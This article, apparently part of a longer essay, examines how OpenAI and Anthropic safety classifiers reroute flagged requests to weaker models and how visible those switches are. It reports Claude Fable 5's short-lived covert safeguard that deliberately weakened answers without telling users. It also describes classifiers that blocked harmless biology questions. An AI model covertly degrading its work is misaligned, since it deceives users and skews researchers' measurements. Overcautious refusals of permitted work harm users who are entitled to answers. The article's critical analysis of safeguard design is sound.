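A user in the OpenAI forum thread passed on what appears to be a message from the company, promising notifications in every version of Codex that would tell people OpenAI was rerouting them and link to the identity check. At the end of April, Vaughan (2026) summarised OpenAI's documentation in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, writing that users could identify a switch from a notice in the product and the model's name in the logs. Vaughan added that OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests after repeated flags. A programmer might then get GPT-5.2 even when changing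 a button's colour, so a notice that appeared only beside suspicious requests would not be enough.

OpenAI uses a different safeguard design for the GPT-5.6 family, which came out in July. Codex holds the response during an additional check and tells the user that this may take longer. If the response passes, it appears as usual. If not, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. During the wait, Codex may offer to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI promises that this safeguard will not change the model without telling the user.

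With this design, a false alarm usually delays the answer rather than making it worse. Users who prefer a fast reply can knowingly choose the smaller model. However, a burst of requests that look risky can trigger the same checks on every later request to the larger models for a while, whatever its subject. OpenAI planned to apply this across ChatGPT and Codex, so a security researcher's work in Codex could slow down an unrelated chat about holiday plans.

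OpenAI stresses that a notice does not mean it has found a violation of its rules. Users can give a response a thumbs-down, but this doesn't lift checks on the account. Anyone who gets repeated blocks on harmless work has to contact support.

OpenAI handles API developers differently. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, programs that use its specialised cybersecurity models through the API may receive an error with the code cyber_policy, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to the model. Developers who need access back within seven days can appeal to support. A developer is unlikely to mistake an error for an answer from the requested model.

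Notifying users does not make the classifier more accurate. In November 2026, *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* relayed a 404 Media report that some Codex users had received warnings or lost their OpenAI accounts for "cyber abuse". One had been reverse engineering the software of Samsung televisions. In late October, an OpenAI engineer had called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming.

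### Two safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos, a model it revealed in April 2026 but withheld from the public because the model was so good at defeating computer security. Boaz Barak of OpenAI urged Anthropic to release it even if that meant sending risky responses to a weaker model, "as we did with codex" (quoted in Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic*).

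On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with stronger safeguards. If a classifier flagged a request about biology or offensive cybersecurity, the Claude app sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and showed a notice. The app did the same with attempts to extract Fable 5's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy.

A second safeguard covered work on building frontier models, such as the infrastructure for training large language models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic used "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported this from page 13 of the model's 319-page system card.

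Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described this second safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model. The system card's wording better fits Goldman's description, that Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answer. If Goldman is right, a label naming the model would have been correct but would still have misled the user. To know what produced an answer, users therefore need to know about deliberate limits on the model as well as its name, version and thinking level.

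Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. Even if all 300 flags were wrong, the false alarm rate for ordinary requests would be only about 0.03%, far below the 1% in the earlier examples about distress. But the estimate doesn't show how many flags were correct, and the effect would have been very uneven. If one request in 1,000 concerned frontier model development and every flag were correct, Anthropic would have weakened 30% of its answers to those requests.

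### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it stopped

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems. Anthropic defended the safeguard by saying that enforcing the ban this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". After the backlash, it also argued, on national security grounds, that foreign adversaries could use Claude to optimise their own chips and erode an American lead.

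Both are reasons for a restriction but not for hiding it. The reason to hide it is presumably that a rival who is refused learns that Anthropic has detected the request, while one who gets a mediocre answer may waste time on it.

An honest user, such as an engineer, might likewise waste days following advice that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried about academics who measure what models can do.

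Suppose a researcher gives 100 tasks in training large models to Fable 5, which would normally solve 80% of them. If the safeguard affects 40 of the tasks and the model solves half of those, its score is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. The researcher would publish 68% as the model's ability and have no way to discover the mistake. With a visible fallback, the researcher could set the 40 tasks aside or report them separately.

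Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to the user "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the practice "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while restricting everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals. This objection applies even when the safeguard is visible.

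Anthropic changed the policy on June 10, the day after the release. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Starting that week, flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The spokesperson warned that false alarms might increase while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

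The reversal was right. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for withholding some of its best model's abilities from people who might misuse them, but it also profits when competitors can't use that model. Customers have little reason to trust a company to decide in secret which of them are competitors. A notice at least lets customers complain about a bad decision and outsiders compare how often such decisions occur.

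### What Claude's users see and can choose

Anthropic has since extended visible fallbacks to its Opus models. It describes the current rules for Fable 5 and 5.1 in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, and those for Opus 5 and 5.5 in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model selected | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
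|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked, no fallback |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked, no fallback |

"Dual-use" requests, such as some questions in virology, could help with medicine or with a weapon. Which model takes over depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough to take over biology requests from stronger models, but Opus 5 has its own fallback for cybersecurity, so cybersecurity requests go to a model one generation older.

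When a classifier flags a message, Claude reruns it on a less capable model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The menu then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. ChatGPT's safety routing, by contrast, was meant to apply message by message while the menu kept showing the user's original choice.

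Claude's approach keeps the menu accurate, but a user who overlooks the notice could spend the rest of a long conversation on the weaker model. Switching back to the stronger one may not work, because the classifiers check everything the model reads. An old request still in the conversation, a file, a stored memory or a web page Claude found in a search can trigger another fallback. A student who asks an innocent question could set off the biology classifier through a search result they never saw, and without a notice they would have no reason to suspect it.

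Users can turn off a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged". Claude then pauses the conversation when it flags a message, and the user can revise the message or manually send it to a less capable model. The safeguard still applies, but users can refuse a substitute, which matters if they are comparing models or would prefer no answer to a weaker one.

Some professionals can also apply for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's two verification programmes, one for defensive cybersecurity and one for life-science organisations. Neither programme covers every model, and the cybersecurity one, for example, does not include Opus 5.5. Other users can report a mistaken block through the feedback button.

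### What developers can see

The API gives developers a more exact record than the app gives its users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the program receives a refusal and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). It gets an answer from another model only if the developer has asked for a fallback in that request. The developer of a service built on Claude also decides what to tell its users about the switch.

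With a fallback in place, the response includes the name of the model that answered, and a usage record lists each model that was tried. The usage record is more reliable for detecting a fallback. After one fallback, later messages in the conversation can go straight to Opus 4.8, and those replies contain no marker of a switch.

One reply can also come from two models. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer, the API can keep the text so far and have Opus 4.8 continue it, with a marker where the models switch. The field for the model's name then shows only Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 wrote the beginning. When a program runs several copies of Claude at once, only the copy that receives the refusal moves to Opus, so a single session may include work from both models.

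### How often are the flags wrong?

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that very often flagged harmless questions. When Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?", the chat was downgraded to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had blocked almost all biology questions because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

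On August 7, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that define harmful content, with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and used them to create new training data. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now reach Fable 5 far more often, but much professional research in areas such as toxicology and drug design still does not reach it.

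The 85% is the fall in all biology fallbacks, not a false alarm rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 50 of them for requests that Anthropic wanted to stop. The new classifier would cause 150. If it still caught all 50, mistaken fallbacks would have dropped from 950 to 100, but two-thirds of the remaining fallbacks would still be mistakes.

According to Anthropic's billing rules, as of September 2026 its false alarm rates were lowest for biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic charges for requests in these categories even if the classifier blocks them before Claude has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where false alarms are evidently more common. At the June launch, it did not charge for them in any category. A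 biologist with a harmless request may therefore now pay for a refusal, which makes the lack of an actual false alarm rate harder to excuse. Neither Anthropic's explanations of these fallbacks nor OpenAI's explanations of the Codex checks include one.

### Codex, Claude and ChatGPT compared

| | ChatGPT, sensitive conversations, autumn 2025 | Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.6 | Claude, Fable 5 and 5.1 |
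|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of acute distress and other sensitive topics | Suspected cyber risk | Suspected cyber or biological risk | Cybersecurity, biology, building frontier models, extracting reasoning |
| Destination | A reasoning model, later GPT-5 Instant | GPT-5.2 | No automatic switch; GPT-5.6 Luna if the user chooses it | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
| Notice | None before the switch; the model's name on request | At first only in logs; a notice in the product by April | A message while the check runs | A notice and a label on the reply |
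| Opt-out | None | None announced | Users can decline the faster model but not the check | A setting that pauses the conversation instead |
| Appeal | None announced for a mistaken switch | Feedback or an identity check | Support, or an application for trusted access | Feedback; verification programmes for some professionals |

Codex and Claude now tell users when a safeguard changes the model in conversations about cyberattacks and biological weapons, even though the worry that attackers can learn from such a notice applies most strongly to those subjects. ChatGPT told users less when they had just written about a bereavement, although that worry hardly applies to them.

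ChatGPT could adopt Claude's notice of a model change more easily than its pause setting. A programmer can wait or rewrite a request after a pause, but when users are in distress, it is safer to switch models and tell them, because a pause could leave someone who may be suicidal without a reply.

Appeals would also work less well in ChatGPT when signs of distress trigger the switch. A security researcher can show an employer's authorisation, and a biologist can apply through a laboratory, but no document proves that an adult is not in crisis, and asking for one would be insulting. A novelist whose sad scenes keep triggering the switch needs a more accurate classifier or a way to tell ChatGPT that the scenes are fiction, though ChatGPT would still have to consider the chance that they aren't.
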